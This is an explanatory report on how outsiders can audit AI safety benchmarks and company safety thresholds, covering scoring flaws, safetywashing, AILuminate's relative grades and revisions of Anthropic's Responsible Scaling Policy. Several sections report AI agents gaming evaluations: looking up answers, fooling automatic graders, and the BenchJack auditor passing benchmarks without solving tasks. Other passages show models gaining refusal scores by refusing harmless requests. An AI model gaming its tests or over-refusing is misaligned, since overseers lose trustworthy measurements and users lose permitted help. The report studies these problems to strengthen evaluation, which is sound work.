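Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tried this on R-Judge, a benchmark that shows a model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each record is safe. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task.) Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. The benchmark's main score, called F1, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A system that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

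F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Giving the same answer for every record beat five of the 21 models tested, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. One of the models best at telling them apart, o3-mini, recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702. If the benchmark instead averaged the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe ones, the constant answer would score 0.5, no better than guessing. An outsider can do this calculation with only the label counts and the scoring rule.

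A model that refuses everything would also get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this pattern among up to 192 models run on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well on two tests of refusal, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which checks whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous. The correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77, where −1 means exactly opposite results and 0 means no relation. A developer could therefore raise its model's refusal score by making the model less useful, so outsiders should ask for results on both kinds of test.

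An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, for example, gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete, so an agent that tries to cause harm and fails gets a safer score than one that succeeds.

Tests of agents have a further weakness because an agent may be able to affect the software that grades it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor called BenchJack and ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks for skills such as coding and using websites. BenchJack found 219 flaws, including poor separation between the agent and the grader, answers the agent could access, excessive permissions and scoring rules that accept the wrong thing. It got a nearly perfect score on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks.

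Repairs worked only on the better-designed benchmarks. After one round of fixes, the original shortcuts barely worked on any benchmark, but a fresh audit found new ones. The share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Two more rounds brought that share below 10% on those four and to zero on two of them. The others would need a redesign. An outsider who learns that a benchmark's makers have fixed a flaw should ask whether anyone has audited the benchmark again since.

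While BenchJack shows what an agent could do, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, looked at what agents had done. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice. They distinguish between finding the answer somewhere the agent shouldn't have looked and satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task. NIST's *Background* to the findings explains that the evaluator's intent is what counts. A shortcut spoils the measurement even if the model broke no stated rule, and it puts models that follow the spirit of the instructions at a disadvantage.

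CAISI had too many old test records to read by hand. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how AI reviewers searched them with a list of known risks for each benchmark and a category for anything else. People then confirmed every reported case of successful cheating. Confirmed cases made up 0.3% of the records for Cybench and 4.8% for a private version of CVE-Bench, both hacking tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, models looked up answers in 0.1% of the records and fooled the grader in 0.2%. These figures are minimums because the reviewers may have missed some cases. CAISI also found many more failed attempts than successful ones. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess an answer on Cybench at least once, and no guess was right.

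SWE-bench Verified appears in both studies. BenchJack could pass almost all of it without fixing any bugs, but very few of the successes in CAISI's records came from cheating. A serious flaw in a test therefore doesn't mean past scores were false. But CAISI's records date from 2025 or earlier, and cheating rates vary widely between tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw two models exploit loopholes in more than 30% of runs, according to Wang, Li and colleagues. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and more capable models generally did so more often.

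Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests of ability. In a test of safe behaviour, a shortcut would make a model look safer than it is. The researchers didn't run BenchJack on any tests of safe behaviour, so its count can't show how common shortcuts are in those tests.

Shortcuts are weak evidence of bad intent, since the auditor found at least one major flaw in each of the ten benchmarks, and many different teams built them. R-Judge's makers could also have chosen F1 out of habit, because it is a standard measure. How makers respond to a reported flaw may be better evidence of their intent. For example, CVE-Bench's developers released a corrected version and explained which loopholes they had closed.

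### Do safety scores just follow general ability?

Suppose a company's new model does better than its last one on a safety benchmark. The company may have made the model safer, or the model may simply be better at answering questions. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the title word for presenting gains in general ability as progress in safety. They developed a way to check for it:

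1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense.
2. They calculated the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it served as its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, then measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the same order.

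| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
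| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour throughout. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the first four benchmarks behaved like additional ability tests. On the last three, more capable models tended to do worse, so a developer couldn't expect to improve its score just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, because a test that gave random scores would have one too.

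BBQ shows that an honest test can be used to support a misleading claim. For comparison with its ambiguous questions, it includes others that give enough information to answer them. Scores on these other questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind and other developers still reported them as safety results.

The more recent *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) confirmed much of this and complicated the rest. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis, after dropping some that barely separated the models or ranked them unreliably. Scores on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to scores on ability tests than to scores on other benchmarks with the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation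 with ability was strongly negative. The results held for models released before and after October 2024.

BBQ's accuracy score was again a problem. Its average correlation with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than with other bias tests. One question mentions a man and a woman who go to the gym and asks who is strong, without giving enough information to tell. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and the score doesn't distinguish these causes. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

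A test's format also affected the rankings. Benchmarks in which an AI model graded written answers tended to agree with one another, even when they were meant to measure different things. In one analysis, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Two safety tests that agree may therefore provide less independent support than they seem to.

A single overall safety score also leaves out a lot. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying trait explained only 47% of the variation between models on their eight benchmarks, while three traits explained 77%. They called the three traits strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, so a company could accurately advertise a high score on one while its model did poorly on the other.

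Wang, Han and colleagues compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best AgentHarm score but was the worst at recognising safe behaviour on R-Judge, where it identified only 4% of the harmless records. Its AgentHarm score might partly reflect an inability to finish harmful tasks.

The same study shows how easily this kind of check can go wrong. On R-Judge, the correlation with MMLU was 0.71 when the researchers averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they counted safe records alone. Among the first seven models, doing well on AgentHarm seemed to go with doing badly on R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64), but the relation disappeared with 18 models (0.02). A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. An outsider should be suspicious of any such claim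 that rests on a handful of models or is made without specifying the score used.

Some safety tests measure something beyond general ability. After the researchers adjusted for scores on two knowledge tests, AgentHarm still had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. With only 19 models in the sample, the plausible range for that correlation was 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so their agreement is evidence that AgentHarm measures that behaviour, but not that it measures safety in general.

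Scores on a fair safety test can still correlate closely with a model's general ability, since a model can't truthfully answer a question about something it doesn't know, and a more competent agent may cause fewer accidents. But when the correlation is high, a better score is weak evidence of any specific work on safety, whatever the test's makers intended. Desai and colleagues don't treat disagreement between tests as a sign of poor construction, because a word like "bias" may cover several different behaviours.

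### Do models do better on this test than on similar ones?

A developer that has tuned its models to a particular test should do better on it than their general ability would predict. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to make that prediction. They put models and benchmarks on a single scale with the equation

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

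C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is predicted to score 50%. If its capability is half a unit above the difficulty and α_b is 2, the predicted score is σ(1), or about 73%. The researchers estimated all these values from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

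They then asked whether models looked more capable on benchmarks that companies like to report. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had ever published a result on it. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, nine reported and ten unreported. They estimated each model's capability separately from the two groups. The capability scale has no natural zero or unit, so the two estimates are comparable only if the groups share a benchmark. They therefore included one benchmark in both groups and repeated the analysis with different choices of shared benchmark.

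On average, models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. The best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap amounts to two or three months of progress.

A gap of that size might arise by chance, so the researchers ran a *permutation test*. They ignored the labels, split the benchmarks into two groups at random and measured the gap again, repeating this 100 times for each choice of shared benchmark. If companies' choices made no difference, the real gap should resemble the random ones.

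Suppose, as an invented example, that a model beats its predicted scores by 4 and 2 points on two reported benchmarks. On two unreported ones, it beats the prediction by 1 point and falls short by 1. The averages are 3 and 0, a gap of 3. There are six ways to choose which two benchmarks count as "reported", and only the real one gives a gap that large. The chance of getting such a gap from a random choice, called the *p-value*, is therefore one in six, or about 17%. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is below 5%. With four benchmarks, it could never be that low, however much the developer had cheated.

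In the real study, the p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. On average, about one random division in five produced a gap at least as large as the real one. Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that developers were tuning models to benchmarks or reporting results selectively. But with so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a modest effect, so the result doesn't rule out either practice.

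The label "optimized-for" is also very loose, because a company may publish a result on a benchmark it never trained for, or train for one it never mentions. Averaging over all models would hide a single company's tuning of a single model, such as the special version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Chatbot Arena. The researchers also deliberately avoided collecting results from models heavily tuned to one benchmark, which makes such tuning harder to find. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the work and employs two of its five authors. The code is public, so others can check the calculations.

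An outsider can use the same equation to examine a suspicious test by comparing actual scores with predicted ones, but an unexpectedly high score can have several causes. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on coding, which is a legitimate choice. A test that wasn't designed to be easy could also produce this pattern if its questions had leaked into the training data.

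The study covered tests of ability. Its method would be harder to apply to safety tests because the equation gives each model a single number, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three traits to describe safety results well. Outsiders could start with the scores for individual questions that Desai and colleagues have published.

The comparison also cannot detect a test that is too easy for every model, although it can reveal one that favours certain models. If all models score well on a benchmark, the equation gives it a low difficulty, and every score matches its prediction.

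## Checking who set the pass mark and whether it moved

How well a safety test protects people depends on its pass mark as well as its difficulty. Even a hard test protects nobody if almost any score counts as a pass. An outsider can ask who chose the mark, how the designers justified it and whether anyone has changed it since. Changes are often the easiest to check, because developers publish dated versions of their safety frameworks.

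### Four ways to justify a pass mark

Designers can set a pass mark by estimating how much harm a system would do and deciding how much the public should accept. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) describe how Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year for every 10,000 people, about the level of risk that people already accept in everyday life. An outsider should be able to redo the estimate from published inputs. Designers should state the accepted level of harm as a separate decision, because better data can correct the estimate but can't settle how many deaths are acceptable.

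A pass mark can also be based on what experts can do. Until February 2026, for example, one of Anthropic's thresholds was a model's ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. To check such a mark, an outsider needs to know who the experts were, what tasks, tools and time they had, and how much their results varied. If ten specialists score between 30% and 70% on a test, with an average of 50%, a model that scores 60% crosses a threshold set at the average but not one set at the best score.

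Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a measure of acceptable risk in safety-critical systems, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. This is a good reason not to call a system safe just because it performs as well as a person. The objection is weaker when human performance is the threshold for a dangerous ability, since a model that can replace a weapons expert is worrying even if it fails in strange ways at other tasks.

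Designers can instead compare a system with current products. They should then publish those products' names, versions and scores, along with the date of the comparison.

Finally, designers can choose a mark just because it seems reasonable. An outsider then has no calculation to redo and can only find out who chose the mark, when, and what it was before.

### AILuminate's moving reference

AILuminate v1.0 measures how often a chatbot gives dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers in 12 categories, from violent crime to privacy. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, built it with the AI Verify Foundation, another non-profit. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains that anyone could join the working group, which chose the hazards by consensus. The paper's authors include employees of Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Intel, as well as many academics and a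 member of the European Commission's AI Office. The three chairs came from Google, Stanford and TU Eindhoven.

Google and Meta were also among the four companies whose systems MLCommons graded first because of public interest, so some of the companies facing the test helped to write it. That makes capture possible but doesn't show that it happened. Companies that sponsored the work could choose to have their systems included in the first results. Ghosh and colleagues don't name these sponsors, so a reader of the paper can't check whether their systems scored well. They acknowledge that there was no public comment period.

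MLCommons bought its prompts from three suppliers and drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool. Developers can request the practice set, and a tenth of it is public. The official set stays secret, as do the details of the AI models that grade the answers. Since both came from the same pool, the public prompts are a fair guide to the secret ones. Neither set imitates an expert attacker who adapts to the model's answers, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that such an attacker would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers.

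The score is the percentage of answers that violate the benchmark's rules. For every grade except the highest, MLCommons divides this score by a reference system's score. The last column shows what the bands would mean if the reference scored 2%.

| Grade | Rule | Violation rate with a 2% reference |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers, whatever the reference | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's rate | Up to 1% |
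| Good | Over half but under 1.5 times the reference's rate | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but under 3 times the reference's rate | 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's rate | 6% or more |

MLCommons sets the reference using the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The reference is the worse of their two scores, so at least two accessible systems always earn a grade of Good or better.

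Suppose a chatbot gives 360 violating answers to the 12,000 official prompts, a rate of 3%. It could receive any of the four lowest grades.

| Reference's violation rate | Chatbot's rate divided by the reference's | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | Poor |
| 1.5% | 2 | Fair |
| 3% | 1 | Good |
| 6% | 0.5 | Very Good |

MLCommons chose this design because it wanted grades to reflect what well-tuned, widely available systems can achieve today, and because it expected the reference to improve, which would make the test stricter over time. It set the mark for Excellent beyond the reach of current systems to encourage progress. It also wanted a single grade that people without technical training could use to decide whether to release, buy or permit a system.

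A relative grade helps a buyer choose between products, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to release one. A grade of "Good" means that a chatbot is about as safe as a leading small open model, so if all such models are unsafe, the chatbot is too. A regulator would need the violation rate itself and some idea of how much harm it implies.

The reference can also become easier to meet. If the three best accessible systems score 1%, 1.2% and 2.4%, the reference is 1.2%, and a chatbot that scores 2% gets a Fair. If the best of the three becomes unavailable, the reference rises to 2.4% and the same chatbot gets a Good. A company couldn't raise the reference by releasing a bad small model, because only the two best systems count.

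Grading errors have a subtler effect. MLCommons tuned its graders to miss as few violations as possible, so they often flag harmless answers. Ghosh and colleagues are partly right that this matters less for a relative grade, because the reference is graded with the same errors, but shared errors also push the ratio of the chatbot's violation rate to the reference's towards 1. Suppose the graders catch every violation and wrongly flag 1% of harmless answers. A chatbot with a true rate of 3% deserves a Poor if the reference's true rate is 1%. But the measured rates would be 3.97% and 1.99%, a ratio just under 2, so the chatbot would get a Fair. With the same graders, a chatbot with no violations would have a measured rate of 1% and miss Excellent.

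An outsider needs four things to reproduce an AILuminate grade: the system's violation rate, the identity and score of both reference systems, the benchmark version and the graders' error rates. MLCommons requires companies to state the version number when they advertise a result and to label results from retired versions as obsolete.

### Eight revisions of Anthropic's framework

AILuminate's pass mark moves by a published rule, but a company can rewrite the pass mark in its own safety framework. Anthropic's changes are unusually easy to follow because it keeps online the old versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, several of them with marked-up comparisons. It published the first version in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. On 2 December 2026, it still listed July's version 3.4 as the newest.

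Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of changes. These are the main ones that affected its thresholds or what happens when a model reaches them.

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Dropped a sixfold safety margin; let six months of improvements accumulate between full assessments, up from three; added a threshold for AI research | Nobody could predict the right margin, and frequent tests left too little time for better ones |
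| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves its security must stop | These insiders have little effect on the risks concerned |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Ended the pause commitment; replaced the AI research thresholds; removed cyber operations | One company can't keep risk low alone |
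| 3.1, April 2026 | Specified that AI progress must double, not researchers' productivity | Readers could take the old wording either way |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Ruled out cases in which AI only keeps progress from slowing down | Such a trend may never accelerate |

Some of these changes are hard to classify as stricter or looser. Before the May 2026 rewrite, the novel-weapons threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. It now applies to models that can replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit, but the weapons need only be about as destructive as COVID-19. Because the threshold now requires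 more help from the model but covers less destructive weapons, an outsider who compared only one of these conditions would get the direction of the change wrong.

A company also deserves a closer look if it loosens a rule just after failing to meet it. Anthropic disclosed when it released version 2.0 that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit, and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. The new version relaxed both rules. The three-day delay was trivial, though, and Anthropic reported both lapses itself. Anthropic also narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the month it first put that standard into effect.

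The clearest case is Anthropic's threshold for AI research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to write an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. The case had to identify the main risks from models with bad goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold.

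That timing looks bad, but Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for its more capable models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that same day. Version 3.0 also introduced regular Risk Reports, which cover all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones.

### The end of the pause commitment

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no such sentence. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says of these recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

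The old commitment also had an exception for competition, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let it do so if any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones under certain conditions.

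Two of those conditions can require Anthropic to delay a highly capable model. One applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. The policy requires no delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which seems the most likely situation. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause anyway.

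Anthropic argued in the policy that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement of version 3.0. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Some of the strongest safeguards would need help from governments, which had moved slowly. Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards in a way that "made compliance easy to achieve", but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

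That last argument has some merit, because a company that wanted to hide a retreat could have kept the pause commitment and quietly made its conditions easy to meet. Anthropic dropped the commitment openly, so everyone could see what it had given up.

Williams and Freund, whose post gives their own views and not GovAI's, at first reacted rather negatively. They thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and might give other companies an excuse to weaken their own promises. They became more positive after studying the details, because Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguards already in place and the Risk Reports would make its reasoning more visible. They also preferred honesty about constraints to promises that nobody would keep. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they thought it could have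 made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of safety spending.

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, raise a more basic objection to companies setting such marks at all. Their paper predates version 3.0 and mainly concerns military uses of AI, so it doesn't assess that version. They draw on Starr's view that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and let society decide which to accept. In AI, they argue, companies and safety-focused organisations have taken over that decision and used talk of an arms race to justify lower standards. A safety policy that weakens when competitors are careless fits their description well.

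Anthropic partly agrees with Khlaaf and West. Its policy states that third parties would ideally decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough. They disagree about what a company should do in the meantime. Khlaaf and West make a strong case about who should decide, but they don't show that removing company thresholds before public ones exist would make anyone safer.

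### A threshold met, with weaker consequences

The later changes to the AI research threshold show how much a threshold can depend on its definitions. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Version 3.4 gives an example in which training resources and methods together normally improve ninefold in a year. Doubling that rate would require an 81-fold improvement in a year, because two normal years give 9 × 9. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably speed up progress by less than that, since research also depends on other inputs.

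Version 3.4 also settled that the threshold isn't met when AI merely offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress used to run at 10 points a year and would now have fallen to 5 without AI tools, but stays at 10 with them. AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but this doesn't count because the overall pace hasn't risen. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. This reason is sensible, but the rule still excludes a case that some readers might have counted.

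Anthropic didn't use these definitions to avoid the threshold for long. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Outsiders can't reproduce the decision because the filing doesn't identify those models or give the size of the expected acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

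The consequences of meeting the threshold had changed more than the threshold itself. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI development, and reaching it would have required, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop states from stealing the model. Since version 3.0, that level of security has been only a recommendation to the industry. At the threshold, Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the findings. Anyone comparing versions should therefore read the required safeguards as well as the thresholds, since a company can weaken the safeguards without changing the threshold.

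Comparing versions shows that a mark moved and when, but not why. The February 2026 changes have at least three possible explanations, which could all be true at once. Anthropic may have been about to reach a threshold and wanted to avoid the duties attached to it. It may have learned that its thresholds were too vague to apply, or concluded that pausing unilaterally would do no good. Anthropic gave the last two as its reasons, and the published text doesn't rule out the first.

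### Three companies side by side

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The frameworks differ most on cyberattacks.

| Company and version | Threshold for cyberattacks | How competitors matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | None | Some commitments depend on competitors' progress and safeguards |
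| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "High": the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. "Critical": with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | It considers "marginal risk", which depends on what other developers do |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | It says its approach protects society only if other organisations offer similar protection |

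Anthropic never set a full cyber threshold. In version 2.2 of its policy, it listed cyber operations as an ability that might need stronger safeguards, promised to keep assessing it and planned to settle the threshold in a later version. Anthropic dropped the subject in version 3.0 without settling it, and none of the later change notes mentions adding a cyber threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the new policy and suggest that Anthropic may have come to believe that cyberattacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues note that the company still tests for cyber abilities, but no result obliges it to add safeguards.

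The wording of the other two also leads to different decisions. OpenAI's thresholds are about what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's is about how much extra harm would result. A model that automates attacks could reach OpenAI's "High" level but not Google DeepMind's threshold if, for example, attackers already had tools that were nearly as good. Neither company gives a number in these definitions, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the same results meet a threshold.

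All three companies acknowledge that their safeguards work less well if others don't match them. This gives each company a reason to wait for the others. Anterola and colleagues warn that when outsiders can't compare or audit thresholds, a company with a weak threshold can claim to be as safe as its competitors, which puts pressure on them to follow.

### Deriving a common threshold

Their remedy is a shared minimum, with a shared way to measure it, that any company could exceed. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm. They divide the risk into separate routes and estimate the harm from each one as

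E[H] = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. They calculate this with and without AI, then multiply the difference, which is the harm that AI adds, by a number for the type of release. That number is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the company's servers, lower for a model restricted to trusted users, and possibly higher for one that anyone can download and modify.

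In an invented example, criminals without AI make 10,000 attempts at some crime each year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $100,000, for a total of $10 million. A new model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, which brings the total to $30 million, so the model adds $20 million of harm. Restricting the model to trusted users might cut the added harm to a fifth, or $4 million. If the company's limit on added harm is $10 million, it could then release the model to trusted users but not to the public.

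A calculation like this lets an outsider see where two people disagree, but its accuracy depends on its inputs. If the evaluator assumed a success rate of 1.3% instead of 2%, the estimated added harm would fall to $9.5 million and the public release would pass. For attacks with several stages, the method multiplies the chances of success at each stage, so small errors compound. Raising the success rate of each stage from 80% to 90% raises a five-stage attack's overall chance of success from 33% to 59%.

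Even the starting figure for current harm is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. If a model increased cybercrime losses by 1%, it would add $5 billion by the global estimate and $166 million by the FBI's count. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use $1 billion in damage as one threshold for a catastrophe, which falls between those two amounts. The comparison is rough because California's figure applies to a single incident, not a year's total.

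The researchers consider a common cyber threshold feasible at roughly the level of OpenAI's "High", where Google DeepMind's wording describes similar harm. They found no equivalent of OpenAI's "Critical" level at the other two companies. They describe their values for attack numbers, success rates and types of release as illustrative. Their best public evidence of what AI can do comes from a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which measures ability under controlled conditions and not how often real crimes succeed. Because the method's numbers are provisional, a company couldn't yet use it to show that a model is safe.

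For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. The same equation still helps identify what is missing, but nobody should treat its output as a limit. This also matters for the companies' current thresholds, because a company that can't estimate the harm has to rely on expert judgement or assertion, and it should say so.

For AI research, Anterola and colleagues gave up on estimating harm because faster AI progress could make many different dangers worse. They propose measuring the normal rate of AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. They found that such a threshold already covers all three companies' wording, which makes it the easiest of the three thresholds for the companies to share.

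An outsider could try this with public data. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark scores, the best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year, so a doubling would mean about 1.1. But scores become public only after a company has done the research that produced them, so outsiders would learn late that the pace had doubled inside a company. Waiting for proof could mean acting after the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic's policy allows for this by counting expected as well as observed progress. That makes an earlier warning possible, but outsiders then depend on forecasts they can't see.

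## Reading the record of how a standard was written

A standard usually comes from a committee that leaves behind drafts, comments, minutes and votes, whereas a company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes. After the Dual EC affair, NIST reviewed its own records to learn how the random number generator had got into a standard. The gaps it found are a good guide to what outsiders should look for in other standards, including those for AI.

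### What NIST's inquiry found

NIST began reviewing its cryptographic work in November 2013. It held no formal investigation, but its staff reconstructed the history and presented it to seven outside experts. They included the cryptographer Ron Rivest, Vint Cerf of Google and a senior executive of ANSI, the institute under which Dual EC had first entered a standard. Kelsey lists four problems that NIST described to them:

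1. NIST relied on NSA for knowledge of elliptic curves that it lacked itself.
2. The editing committee was insular, and ignored or played down comments from outside.
3. Dual EC had a champion on the committee, and members wanted existing products to comply with the standard.
4. NIST kept poor records and managed the project loosely.

The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) includes the experts' individual reports. In his, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten explains how these problems reinforced each other. Committees work by compromise, so they often accept a harmless-seeming proposal if one member is determined to pass it. NIST was supposed to exercise its own judgement, but it adopted too much of the ANSI text. It had no specialists in elliptic curves on its staff, and its few cryptographers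 spent their time on the parts they understood. When researchers found that the output was biased, NSA said no repair was needed, and NIST accepted this.

Poor records slowed the inquiry. NIST's staff struggled to find old drafts, notes and minutes because each author had filed things differently. The standard listed NSA's coauthors only in the acknowledgements, not on the title page. The visitors also had to wait for NIST's correspondence with NSA, because NSA reviewed it before release.

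An older case shows why outsiders need the reasons behind a standard as well as its text. In the 1970s NIST's predecessor consulted NSA on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher based on an IBM design. The published version had a shorter key than IBM's and unexplained changes to its internal lookup tables, and cryptographers were suspicious of both. Years later they found that the new tables protected DES against a kind of attack that hadn't been publicly known. The shorter key did weaken the cipher, because cutting it from 64 bits to 56 left an attacker with 256 times fewer keys to try. Felten knew of no technical justification for the cut, and NIST has no written record of the decision. NSA had advised on both changes, and outsiders couldn't tell from the published text that one helped users and the other harmed them.

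### The rules that followed

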